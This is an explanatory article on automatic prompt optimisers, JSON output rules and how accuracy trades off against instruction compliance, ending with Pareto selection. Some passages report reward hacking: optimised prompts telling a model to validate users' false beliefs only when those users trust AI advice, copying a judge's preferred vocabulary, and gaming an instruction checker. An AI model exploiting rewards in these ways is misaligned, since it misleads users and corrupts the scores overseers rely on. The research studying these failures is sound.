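Requiring JSON with a single field for reasoning barely lowered accuracy. Haiku did badly on the long form mainly because about half of its responses in the main experiment hit the output length limit. Quadrupling the limit raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit, so the limit doesn't explain its loss. A prose prompt that asked for the same details as the long form lowered its accuracy by about 9 points, and putting them in JSON lowered it by another 19.

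The long form may sometimes hurt strong models too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with it, but 60% and 63% in two later runs. Fan concludes that strong models have enough spare capacity to handle the format and attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, but Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed the same.

There is still disagreement about enforcement. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it cannot hurt if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same. Let $y^*$ be the correct answer in the required format, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at step $t$ of writing it. Then

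$$P_{\text{enforced}}(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(y^*).$$

Blocking a token redistributes its probability among the permitted ones, so the correct answer, if still permitted, can only become more likely. In experiments with open models, blocking tokens matched or beat unrestricted output when everything else was equal. But the proof that blocking helps assumes the reasoning is fixed, so it gives no guarantee when the blocked tokens would have been part of the reasoning.

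This may be why *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such different results. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B but by 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, while asking for JSON without enforcing it had a small effect that was sometimes positive. Perhaps enforcement stopped Llama from reasoning before it answered, though this is a guess.

A format rule can lower accuracy, as Tam and colleagues found, but much of the loss is avoidable, as their critics argued. A simple JSON rule seems to lower accuracy little or not at all in newer closed models and by a few points in smaller open ones. Losses of 20 points or more tend to come from long forms, tight length limits or a setup that leaves no room for reasoning. If the question-answering company's JSON object has fields only for the answer and the citations, the company could add a reasoning field that its software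 ignores. The output would still be a single JSON object, and the model could identify Andrew Wood before naming his band.

### Many instructions at once

System prompts often contain far more than four requirements, and compliance falls as they accumulate. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew random sets of instructions from a pool of 22, added them to requests for advice, and measured the share that each model followed:

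| Instructions in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| 16 | 62% | 54% | 26% |
| 20 | 60% | 43% | 20% |

Some of this collapse is unavoidable, because the researchers did not filter out contradictions. For example, "output valid JSON" is incompatible with nine of the other instructions, including those that ask for Markdown headings. If a prompt includes the JSON rule and has 20 of the 22 instructions in total, it must also include at least seven of those nine. A model that obeys the JSON rule can follow at most 13 of the 20, or 65%. A model that ignores the rule gives up only one instruction and can score higher, even though its output would be useless to an operator whose software expects JSON.

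Models also fail to follow some instructions together even when they are compatible. In tests of instruction pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never wrote exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions in the same answer. About 12% of the compatible pairs failed clearly more often than the success rates for the separate instructions would predict, although the reported confidence interval (4.6% to 11.6%) suggests that the true share is a little lower.

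Even without such clashes, small failure rates add up. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that failures compound almost multiplicatively across 36 requirements and 15 models. A model that meets each requirement 95% of the time would meet all ten requirements in a prompt about 60% of the time, and all twenty about 36% of the time. Compliance with rules about structure and order also fell twice as fast as compliance with rules about words. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction's place in the list also affects compliance.

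Anand and Chattaraj then tried to recover some of the loss by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the prompt. Sonnet grouped the instructions by type, merged overlapping ones, and added a note on which to follow when two conflicted. For prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, the share of instructions followed rose by 11.0 points for GPT-5 mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It fell by 1.2 points for Sonnet itself, which could be due to chance. In a further test on nine models from three providers, models that had followed fewer of the original instructions generally gained more, and no provider's strongest model gained more than 4 points.

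The researchers suggest that a strong model works out the structure of a messy prompt by itself, while a weaker one needs it stated explicitly. Padding the prompt or reordering the instructions hardly helped the weaker models, so the rewriting itself seems to matter. But rewriting helped less than the researchers had predicted, and even after the rewrite, GPT-5 mini followed only about a third of the instructions in the longest prompts.

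The notes on conflicts may be a weakness of this method. A note that prioritises the Markdown headings over JSON could raise the share of instructions followed but break the operator's software. A prompt optimiser that merges instructions could make the same mistake if its compliance score weights every requirement equally.

### When ignoring an instruction raises the score

A model can gain accuracy by disobeying an instruction that directly conflicts with giving the correct answer. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models ordinary tasks with unusual instructions. The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a maths problem. The researchers kept the original answer key, so a model that ignored the instruction and solved the original task still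 scored as accurate.

They measured disobedience only on items that the model could solve:

$$\text{failure rate} = P\big(\hat{y}^{\,\text{ns}} = y \;\big|\; \hat{y}^{\,\text{s}} = y\big),$$

where $y$ is the answer in the key, and $\hat{y}^{\,\text{s}}$ and $\hat{y}^{\,\text{ns}}$ are the model's answers under the standard and non-standard instructions. Without this condition, a model that can't do the task would look obedient. These are the results on a reading test for middle-school students:

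| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy, normal instruction | Accuracy, told to choose a wrong option | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70% | 69% | 96% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 75% | 81% |
| 9 billion | 93% | 25% | 25% |
| 27 billion | 95% | 4% | 4% |

The smallest model almost completely ignored the instruction and scored 69%, while the largest nearly always obeyed it and scored 4%. An optimiser that used this answer key would penalise compliance and favour wordings that made the largest model ignore the instruction too. Few operators ask for wrong answers, but the airline's rule against discussing the weather creates the same problem if the test set gives points for weather reports.

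Larger models generally followed instructions more often, with exceptions. On one set of maths problems, the failure rate rose from 5% in the 9-billion-parameter model to 18% in the 27-billion-parameter model. The study covers only one family of models and one unusual instruction per task, so the exact rates may not apply to other models or instructions.

How an instruction was worded strongly affected whether the mid-sized models followed it. When the 9-billion-parameter model had to reverse the sentiment of financial news, its failure rate averaged 57% across three versions of the instruction, with a standard deviation of 47 points. With a spread that wide, the model must have followed at least one version nearly every time and failed to follow at least one other most of the time. An optimiser could easily find the version that works, but only if its score rewards following the instruction.

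## What happens to instructions when the optimiser scores only accuracy?

An optimiser that scores only accuracy doesn't reward compliance with the operator's other instructions, but it won't necessarily reduce it. Han and Kim tested this on the question-answering prompt with four requirements. Nearly all of the heavy apparent damage to citations, abstention and answer length came from a limit on output length, and it disappeared when they raised the limit. The optimised prompts did lead the model to write text outside the JSON object, and whether that matters depends on the operator's software.

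### A preregistered test of three optimisers

Han and Kim ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 and IFEval, three times for each combination, or 27 runs in total. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed new prompts. The optimisers could rewrite the whole system prompt but couldn't add worked examples. They received only the target metric. For the two question-answering tasks, this was *exact match*, the share of answerable questions on which the model's answer matches the reference answer. For IFEval, it was the share of instructions followed.

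The HotpotQA test set had 300 answerable questions and 150 that the researchers had made unanswerable by removing the supporting paragraphs. SQuAD 2.0 supplied 200 of each kind, and IFEval supplied 291 prompts. Short programs checked every requirement, so the results don't depend on a person's or a model's judgement.

The study was *preregistered*: the researchers fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs, so they could not pick whichever analysis looked best afterwards. They recorded the plan in their own code repository and not with an outside registry, which makes it harder for others to verify. The plan contained four predictions:

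1. Each optimiser causes a net regression on at least one requirement.
2. New violations are more common than the *noise floor*, which is the rate at which they appear when the same seed prompt runs twice.
3. A simple gate, meaning a rule that rejects or penalises prompts that break requirements, prevents at least half of the new violations and costs no more than one point of the target metric.
4. Regressions occur mainly where the optimiser has deleted a requirement's key phrase. The researchers labelled this prediction exploratory.

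The noise floor was low. Between two runs of the seed prompt, no requirement had new violations on more than 0.7% of items.

### More right answers and more broken requirements

All three optimisers more than doubled exact match on HotpotQA, and compliance with three requirements appeared to collapse:

| HotpotQA, 200-token limit | Seed prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
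| Citations, net regression (points) | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Abstention, net regression (points) | – | 18.9 | 22.4 | 10.4 |
| Answer length, net regression (points) | – | 26.6 | 46.1 | 13.6 |
| Outputs with no JSON object | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |

The model wrote UNANSWERABLE on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions under the seed prompt, but on only 22.2% under MIPROv2's prompts. An operator who saw these figures would probably not deploy any of the prompts.

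The first prediction held for all three optimisers by the researchers' criterion. The second held clearly on HotpotQA, where new violations exceeded the noise floor in all 36 comparisons. The fourth prediction failed. The optimised prompts almost always still contained the key phrases, so deletion could not explain the regressions.

The other two tasks showed little harm. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 35.0% to between 72.0% and 78.0%, while violations of the abstention rule fell by 2.0 to 5.7 points. This is surprising because the optimisers had seen only answerable questions.

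On IFEval, the seed prompt already scored 90.8%, and optimisation changed this by less than one percentage point. A few instruction groups met the formal criterion for a regression, but only because the same item changed from pass to fail in all three runs. Han and Kim sensibly do not treat these as real regressions.

### Answers that ended too soon

The three kinds of violation rose and fell together across the HotpotQA runs, which suggested a common cause. That cause appears to be missing JSON objects. In the last two rows of the table, each optimiser's regression in answer length is almost the same as its share of outputs with no JSON object. Answer length regressed because there was often no answer to measure, not because short answers had become long.

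The study limited each answer to 200 tokens. With the seed prompt, the model usually output the JSON object straight away, using far fewer tokens. With the optimised prompts, it often restated the question and worked through the paragraphs first, and it sometimes reached the limit before writing the object. The researchers had decided in advance that an output without an object would score zero for correctness and count as violating every applicable content requirement.

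Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 (98.4%) came from outputs without a readable object. The researchers did not record why each output ended, but all 1,629 such outputs were exactly 200 tokens long, so they were almost certainly cut off at a length limit.

These were still real failures, because a customer gets no answer when the model stops before giving one. But the measure counted one failure several times and mislabelled it, so strengthening the citation rule would not have fixed the 41.6-point regression in citations.

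Han and Kim then looked only at items where both the seed prompt and the optimised prompt had produced an object. Net regression on every content requirement was within 3 points of zero. This comparison is not enough on its own, because it leaves out the questions on which the model reasoned longest, and the model might have broken more requirements on those. So the researchers ran the same prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens. This time, all 4,500 outputs contained a readable object:

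| HotpotQA, 1,024-token limit | Seed prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Citations, net regression (points) | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Abstention, net regression (points) | – | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Answer length, net regression (points) | – | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning before the object | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |

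Compliance with the citation rule was now slightly better than under the seed prompt, and compliance with the other two content requirements had barely changed. Accuracy also rose, most for MIPROv2, which went from the worst of the three optimisers to the best. An operator who compares optimisers under one output limit and deploys the winner under another could easily pick the wrong optimiser.

The optimisers chose prompts that lost up to half of the answers, even though they had worked under the 200-token limit themselves. The grader was lenient, so a preamble didn't lower the score when the object still fitted within the limit. When the object didn't fit, the prompt lost that item. These prompts still scored higher because their extra right answers outweighed the lost ones.

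### How much the preamble matters depends on the parser

With the larger limit, the model still wrote reasoning before the JSON object in a quarter to almost two thirds of outputs, although the prompt asked for JSON "and nothing else". Format compliance was already poor before optimisation. With the seed prompt, 90.4% of outputs on HotpotQA and 99.5% on SQuAD 2.0 failed the strict check, which accepts only valid JSON with nothing around it. The usual fault was a *code fence*, the pair of marks around a block of code in Markdown. Optimisation improved compliance by this check. At 200 tokens, the share of HotpotQA outputs that passed rose from 9.6% to 19.2% with GEPA, 32.7% with MIPROv2 and 63.6% with TextGrad.

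A fence and a preamble break the same rule, but they don't cause the same trouble for a *parser*, the program that reads the output. Some parsers are tolerant. The one in *IDEAL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on the layout of rooms, tries four methods in order and stops at the first that works:

1. Trim blank space from the ends and read the rest as JSON.
2. Remove a code fence.
3. Take the first complete object from the surrounding text.
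4. Add missing closing brackets to an output that ended too soon.

None of these can help if the output ends before the object begins. For the question-answering company, the possible outcomes are:

| Model output | Strict parser | Parser that only removes fences | Tolerant parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object alone | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The object in a code fence | **rejects** | accepts | accepts |
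| Reasoning, then the object | **rejects** | **rejects** | accepts |
| Reasoning that ends before the object | **rejects** | **rejects** | **rejects** |

A parser that only removes fences would accept roughly 92% of the seed prompt's outputs. With the larger output limit, it would accept at most 61% of GEPA's, 38% of MIPROv2's and 74% of TextGrad's. These optimised prompts therefore do better than the seed prompt with a strict parser, but much worse with one that removes fences. With a tolerant parser, there would be no difference if the output limit is generous.

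A parser described as "strict" may still accept outputs that contain more than JSON. In *templar* (2026), a system that creates templates for radiology reports, the "strict" method removes fences and separate blocks of reasoning before it reads the JSON. It still rejected 115 of 409 outputs, most of them because they ended too soon.

Researchers also differ in how they count an unreadable output. Han and Kim counted it as wrong, while Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, excluded such outputs from their accuracy figures. One of their prompts produced unreadable output 42% to 61% of the time, so they dropped that prompt from their main comparison. An optimiser that automatically excluded unreadable outputs could favour a prompt that rarely produces a usable answer but is usually right when it does. Han and Kim recommend reporting the rate of unreadable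 and unfinished outputs next to accuracy, which would expose such a prompt.

Even when a parser tolerates the preamble, the operator generally pays for its tokens and waits while the model writes them. The 90th-percentile output length was 85 tokens under the seed prompt and 235 to 355 tokens under the optimised prompts.

### Two attempts to protect the requirements

Han and Kim tested two gates as simple points of comparison. Neither met the target in the third prediction.

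After an ordinary run, the *selection gate* compared the run's three best prompts with the seed prompt on validation items and 50 extra unanswerable questions. A prompt passed only if it had no net regression on any requirement outside the target metric. The best prompt that passed was selected, and if none passed, the operator kept the seed prompt.

On HotpotQA, this gate rejected all 21 optimised prompts. New violations returned to the noise floor, but exact match also fell back to 18.7%. On SQuAD 2.0, the gate kept an optimised prompt in five of nine runs, and average exact match was between 49.7% and 61.2%, compared with at least 72.0% without it.

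The HotpotQA rejections resulted from the 200-token output limit, which caused nearly all of the regressions. The rule was also too strict for the amount of data. With 150 to 200 items, a single item changing from pass to fail can get a prompt rejected, and the noise floor of 0.7% is about one item in 150. In three runs, the gate rejected the seed prompt when comparing it with itself. Raising the output limit might not have been enough for the optimised prompts to pass, because GEPA's and TextGrad's prompts still regressed by an average of half a point on abstention at 1,024 tokens, and the rule allowed no regression.

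The *in-loop gate* acted during optimisation, in 27 further runs. Any output that broke a requirement scored zero even if its answer was right, and the optimiser received a description of the violation. GEPA and TextGrad responded with prompts that followed the format far more often but were less accurate:

| HotpotQA | Seed prompt | GEPA, no gate | GEPA, gate | TextGrad, no gate | TextGrad, gate |
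|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON and nothing else, 200 tokens | 9.6% | 19.2% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| Exact match, 200 tokens | 19.3% | 53.6% | 47.4% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| Exact match, 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 54.9% | 54.9% | 42.8% |
| Reasoning before the object, 1,024 tokens | 2.7% | 38.9% | 25.7% | 25.7% | 13.1% |

The gate lowered GEPA's exact match by 6 points at 200 tokens and 7 at 1,024, and TextGrad's by 14 and 12 points. New violations fell by 28% to 69%, depending on the requirement, and for most requirements the reduction fell short of the 50% target. One TextGrad run came close to meeting the whole criterion. It removed over 90% of new violations and gained 1.7 points on the target metric, but the confidence interval reached down to −1.3 points, just beyond the one-point loss the researchers had allowed.

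Under this gate, MIPROv2 returned the seed prompt in all six question-answering runs. The seed prompt scored close to zero because its answers came in code fences, and Han and Kim could not determine why none of MIPROv2's own prompts replaced it. The gate scored a correct answer inside a code fence as zero, the same as no answer, although most operators could remove the fence with a line of code.

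The third prediction failed, but GEPA's gated prompts were still 28 points more accurate than the seed prompt at 200 tokens and produced valid output almost eight times as often. An operator who starts from a poor prompt can improve both scores at once. The trade-off appears only when choosing between prompts that are already much better than the seed.

In the table, groups of prompts that produced more preambles also had higher exact match at 1,024 tokens, from the seed prompt up to MIPROv2's ungated prompts. But preambles cannot account for the whole gain. With TextGrad's gated prompts, about 59 of the 450 outputs had a preamble, yet the model answered about 70 more questions correctly than with the seed prompt, so at least 11 of those must have another explanation. The optimised prompts may have led the model to phrase answers the way the reference answers do, which exact match rewards.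 The large gain on SQuAD 2.0, where most questions take only one step, also suggests this. An operator could keep this part of the gain without breaking the format rule.

### What one small study can support

The study used one task model, took all its models from one company, and did not include a planned repeat with an open model. Another model might write reasoning before its JSON less often, or might start from a seed prompt that already produces clean output. The second difference matters because the code fences produced with this study's seed prompt left the strict format score almost no room to fall.

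The optimisers also had small budgets. Each run could call the task model at most 500 times and tried between 1 and 10 distinct prompts. A longer search might find prompts that let the model reason less and answer just as well, or prompts that exploit the metric more thoroughly.

The researchers estimate that, with only three runs per optimiser on each task, the study could reliably detect only net regressions of about 15 points or more. They planned the analysis of unfinished outputs and the rerun at 1,024 tokens only after seeing the first results, and they did no significance tests on the rerun. Still, raising the output limit removed the large regressions with the prompts unchanged, which is strong evidence that the limit caused them. The study gives weaker evidence that optimisation does not harm citations, abstention and length, since it could have missed a loss of a few points.

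The citation check was lenient too. It required at least one citation on answerable questions, and every cited title had to appear in the input. A model that cited all ten paragraphs every time would have passed without showing the company's customers which ones the answer came from.

The whole study cost $88.11 in model fees, so an operator can afford to run the same checks on its own prompt. Those results would be more informative to the operator than these, which come from a different model and different requirements.

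### Bloated prompts and overly strict rules

Optimisers can distort instructions even when the score measures compliance. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) compares existing optimisers with a new one of the same name. The new optimiser takes two prompts, has a model choose the better output without seeing the prompts, and then rewrites the losing prompt. One test used 148 IFEval prompts that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. TextGrad and PrefPO rewrote each prompt separately so that outputs would pass the benchmark's checks.

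TextGrad's rewritten prompts were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals, and PrefPO's were 4.7 times as long. In a separate test on nine reasoning tasks, 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive, although some of the repetition may come from the worked examples that MIPROv2 was allowed to add in that test.

One original prompt asked for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, with "Is there anything else I can help with?" as the last line. TextGrad turned this into 4,002 characters of rules. The new prompt bans apostrophes, quotation marks, contractions and accented letters, so the poem can no longer include the word "café" with its accent. It also tells the model to confirm that the last character has the ASCII code 63. PrefPO's version has 350 characters. Both versions passed all 20 test runs, so scoring did not favour the shorter one, but changing the last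 line later would mean finding and editing many more rules in TextGrad's version.

Singhal and colleagues call a rule *prompt hacking* when it is stricter than the task requires and makes the task's checks easier to pass. In one case, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". A model judge found prompt hacking in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the difference between the optimisers is more reliable than either rate. No humans checked these verdicts.

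"Hacking" is a strong word for some of this. An answer with 65 sentences still meets a minimum of 50, and aiming above the minimum is sensible when a model counts badly. The 86% therefore doesn't mean that most of TextGrad's prompts led to violations. The harm is that users get longer or stiffer answers than the operator asked for, which the compliance score doesn't measure.

Telling an optimiser to make only minimal changes may also lower its pass rate. When Singhal and colleagues gave PrefPO this instruction, its prompts were 2.2 times the original length and the judge flagged 31% of them, but all 20 outputs passed on only 75.7% of tasks, compared with 82.4% for ordinary PrefPO and 84.5% for TextGrad. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true difference could be smaller.

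For the reasoning tasks, the researchers told PrefPO's rewriting model to keep the answer-formatting rules because the grader needed them. An operator could add a similar instruction to any optimiser that accepts instructions. This would protect a requirement's wording, but the HotpotQA prompts had mostly kept their wording and the model answering them still wrote preambles.

### When a faulty score ends up in the prompt

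Instructions probably suffer the worst damage when the score rewards the wrong behaviour. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes two cases from a production system. In one, the optimiser removed correct compliance rules from a prompt because some of the labels it learned from were wrong. In the other, a new prompt copied the vocabulary that a judging model preferred. The share of explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Two incidents can't establish how common such failures are.

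Biddulph and Carroll created the problem on purpose. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, they ran GEPA in three environments, each with a reward that a model could exploit:

- **Hinted MMLU** has multiple-choice questions, half of which come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint where there is one and answering correctly otherwise.
- **Targeted Sycophancy** has simulated users with false or far-fetched beliefs. The reward favours agreeing with users who have a history of trusting AI advice, but not with sceptical ones.
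- **Word Chain** asks for a chain of linked words, such as "rock", "roll", "dice", and then for a critique of it. The grader reads the critique, so a model that admits to weak links can lose points.

When GEPA's prompts led to frequent exploitation of the reward, they usually contained a plain description of the strategy. One prompt for the simulated users had the model check its record of the user's past behaviour, then "DEBUNK" the belief if the user consults professionals or checks facts, or "VALIDATE" it if the user acts on advice without review. The researchers also trained models on the same rewards by reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights instead of its prompt. At similar rates of exploitation, those models mentioned the strategy less consistently in their reasoning.

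The researchers then had a language model delete only the passages that described the exploit. The score that GEPA had optimised generally went down, while the score for what the researchers actually wanted went up and exploitation became less common. The remaining text evidently contained some useful advice, so an operator who finds a bad passage doesn't have to throw away the whole prompt.

Deletion would probably work less well on the HotpotQA prompts than in the three artificial environments, where the deleted passages had raised only a faulty score. A HotpotQA passage that makes the model reason before writing its JSON breaks the format rule, but it also seems to produce more right answers, so removing it would lower accuracy.

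Checking what the optimiser added to a prompt is more useful than checking which requirements it kept, but it can miss things. In some cases, the deletion left behind phrases that still encouraged the exploit. One told the model that it was "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the hinted answer more often when the hint looked like such a script. An optimised prompt also need not describe something that the model already does. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often omitted the critique of its work even before optimisation, so the optimised prompt did not necessarily mention the omission. Similarly, the model added code fences on HotpotQA under a seed prompt that asked for only JSON.

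## How does Pareto selection over two scores work?

An optimiser that scores prompts only on correctness returns a single winner. *Pareto selection* scores each prompt on both correctness and compliance, and discards a prompt only if another tested prompt is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The operator then chooses among the prompts that remain. Comparing the scores is simple, and most of the difficulty is in designing useful ones.

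### Turning checks into a compliance score

To compute both scores, a grader records for each test item whether the answer is right and whether the output passes each compliance check that applies. Correctness is easy to average, but there are several reasonable ways to average the compliance checks, and they can rank prompts differently.

Suppose the question-answering company compares two prompts on a test set where a tenth of the questions are unanswerable. With the first prompt, the model never writes UNANSWERABLE but follows every other rule. With the second, it adds a preamble to a tenth of its outputs and makes no other mistakes.

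| Way of averaging | Never abstains | Preamble on a tenth of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all checks passed | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Share of outputs that pass every check | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Pass rate for each requirement, then the average of the four | 75.0% | 97.5% |

Only the last method separates the two prompts. With $R$ requirements, it is

$$K_{\text{req}}(p) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{\text{passes on requirement } r}{\text{items to which } r \text{ applies}}.$$

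It makes rare conditional rules visible but also makes the score noisier. In a test set of 150 items, the abstention rate would be calculated from 15 outputs, each of which would move the average by 1.7 points.

A single failure can also lower both correctness and compliance. Under Han and Kim's strict rule for unreadable outputs, one cut-off output on an answerable HotpotQA question lost the chance of a right answer and failed three compliance checks.

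Being too forgiving with unreadable outputs can be worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote the instructions for a model that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, and the model stopped giving ratings. The test software silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Because 3 was closer to the human ratings than the model's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser selected the broken prompt. In another case, a new prompt asked for a list where the scoring script expected a single JSON object. The script crashed, and correct answers could score zero.

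### Checks by code and checks by a model

When a model has to judge whether a requirement is met, the compliance score also depends on how reliable that model is. Purpura and colleagues used programs to check formatting, vocabulary and grammar, and a model judge to check meaning and business or legal rules. The judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.82.

Stronger judges can be about as reliable as people. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave 18 models 2,458 outputs, each with one requirement to check. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's success rate on outputs that meet the requirement and on outputs that don't. On research reports, the best judge scored 94.7% and human annotators scored 94.5%. On the work logs of coding agents, a different judge scored 89.4% and human annotators scored 90.5%.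 Judges generally did better with format than with logic or facts on research reports.

Errors at this rate blur a comparison but needn't reverse it. If a judge is right 90% of the time on both passing and failing outputs, a prompt with true compliance $K$ gets a measured score of

$$0.9K + 0.1(1-K) = 0.1 + 0.8K.$$

True scores of 95% and 70% would come out as 86% and 66%. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 20, but the order stays the same. The order can change when the judge's errors depend on wording, because the optimiser controls the wording.

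This happened in the case mentioned earlier, where a judge's approval rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision. Wahi's system reviewed contract clauses, and each case received three separate scores for classifying the clause correctly, quoting the right passage, and giving an explanation that a judge considered equivalent to a human reviewer's. The judge favoured certain terms, so the optimiser rewrote the prompt to make every explanation begin with a fixed preamble full of them.

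Wahi attributes the whole gain to vocabulary. Some of it may have been justified, because a judge of this kind had also failed a correct explanation that lacked a standard phrase, so the starting score of 23.1% may have been too low. The review sets were small, mostly with fewer than 20 cases. But the rise is not evidence of better explanations, and keeping the scores separate made that easy to see. If the other two scores had stayed level, an average of all three would have risen by 19 points and looked like progress.

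Improving the judge's instructions may not solve this. Wahi rewrote the code-rating judge's scoring guide over four rounds, with no lasting gain. Having the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6% to 51.9%, although another model had produced most of those ratings.

Programs that check instruction compliance can pass bad answers. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) added to a request the rule that the answer must contain exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed the check. Three judge models rated this reply 2.00 out of 10 on average, against 9.33 for the same model's answer without the rule. When the researchers trained small models to pass such checks, average compliance rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average quality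 fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. A compliance score therefore needs to be paired with a correctness score for the same outputs.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

With correctness $C$ and compliance $K$, prompt $p$ *dominates* prompt $q$ if

$$C(p) \ge C(q) \quad\text{and}\quad K(p) \ge K(q),$$

and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. The *Pareto front* of a set of tested prompts $P$ contains the prompts that no other prompt in the set dominates:

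$$F = \{\,p \in P : \text{no } q \in P \text{ dominates } p\,\}.$$

Here is an invented example with a seed prompt, P0, and five rewritten versions:

| Prompt | Correctness | Compliance | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 (seed) | 0.62 | 0.90 | P4 |
| P1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | – |
| P2 | 0.74 | 0.79 | – |
| P3 | 0.70 | 0.77 | P2 |
| P4 | 0.66 | 0.95 | – |
| P5 | 0.78 | 0.68 | P1 |

The Pareto front is P1, P2 and P4. An operator has no reason to use any of the other prompts if these two scores are accurate and cover everything that matters. For example, P4 is better than the seed prompt on both scores.

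Moving from P4 to P1 raises correctness by 14 points and lowers compliance by 25. Pareto selection shows this trade-off but doesn't reduce it. None of the six prompts scores both 0.80 on correctness and 0.95 on compliance, so the optimiser's proposing step would have to generate a new prompt that does. Such a prompt would dominate all six, and the table would no longer show a trade-off.

Dominance depends only on which prompt scores higher, not by how much. Zhao, Yoon and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to use dominance when scores are hard to calibrate, in *Pareto Prompt Optimization*. If a stricter grader halved every compliance score in the table, the same prompts would be on the front.

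But Pareto selection does not correct for a faulty score. Wahi's contract prompt with the fixed preamble was as precise as the prompt it replaced, and the judge scored it much higher. It therefore dominates the earlier prompt on those two scores, and Pareto selection would have discarded the earlier one.

Test settings can also change whether one method's prompts dominate another's. On Han and Kim's averages for exact match and valid JSON, TextGrad's ungated prompts dominate MIPROv2's with the 200-token limit, but not with the larger limit, where MIPROv2 has the higher exact match.

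The two averages also don't show how often a single output is both correct and compliant. If compliance in the table means passing every check, the share of outputs that are both could be anywhere from 53% to 74% for P2, 50% to 70% for P1, and 61% to 66% for P4. Any of the three could therefore be the best prompt for an operator who can only use outputs without faults. That operator should measure this joint share directly and maximise it as a single score, which doesn't require a Pareto front.

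GEPA also uses the term "Pareto", but it compares prompts on individual test items and not on two overall scores.

### Why no weighted sum selects P2

A common alternative is to add the scores with fixed weights and keep the prompt with the highest total. With weight $w$ on correctness, the total is

$$S_w(p) = w\,C(p) + (1-w)\,K(p).$$

P2 beats P1 only if

$$0.74w + 0.79(1-w) > 0.80w + 0.70(1-w),$$

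which simplifies to $0.09(1-w) > 0.06w$, or $w < 0.60$. P2 beats P4 only if $0.08w > 0.16(1-w)$, or $w > 0.667$. No weight meets both conditions. P4 wins for every weight below about 0.641, and P1 wins for every weight above it.

This is because moving along the front from P4 to P2 loses 2 points of compliance for each point of correctness gained, while moving from P2 to P1 loses only 1.5. An operator whose weights favour the first step will therefore always favour the second too.

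*ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for problems with several goals, calls points like P2 *unsupported*. When the options are a limited set, as with tested prompts, a weighted sum can miss such points whatever the weights. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that if the front curves inwards along its whole length, a weighted sum finds only the two ends. An operator who tries many weights may therefore still not see all the options.

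Missing P2 is not much of a loss if only average scores matter. An operator could send four sevenths of its users to P1 and the rest to P4, and this mixture would average 0.74 for correctness and 0.807 for compliance, which dominates P2. But some users would always get the prompt with 70% compliance, and a company that promises consistent behaviour may prefer P2's 79% for everyone.

Other ways of combining the scores can select P2. One way is to choose the prompt whose lower score is highest. P2's lower score is 0.74, compared with 0.70 for P1 and 0.66 for P4. Another way is to set a minimum compliance score, such as 0.75, and choose the most accurate prompt that reaches it.

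### Measuring a front and keeping it spread out

To compare two fronts, researchers often use *hypervolume*, which for two scores is simply an area. They choose a low reference point and measure the region between it and the front, so that every point in the region is no better than some prompt on the front. From the reference point (0.5, 0.5), the example gives:

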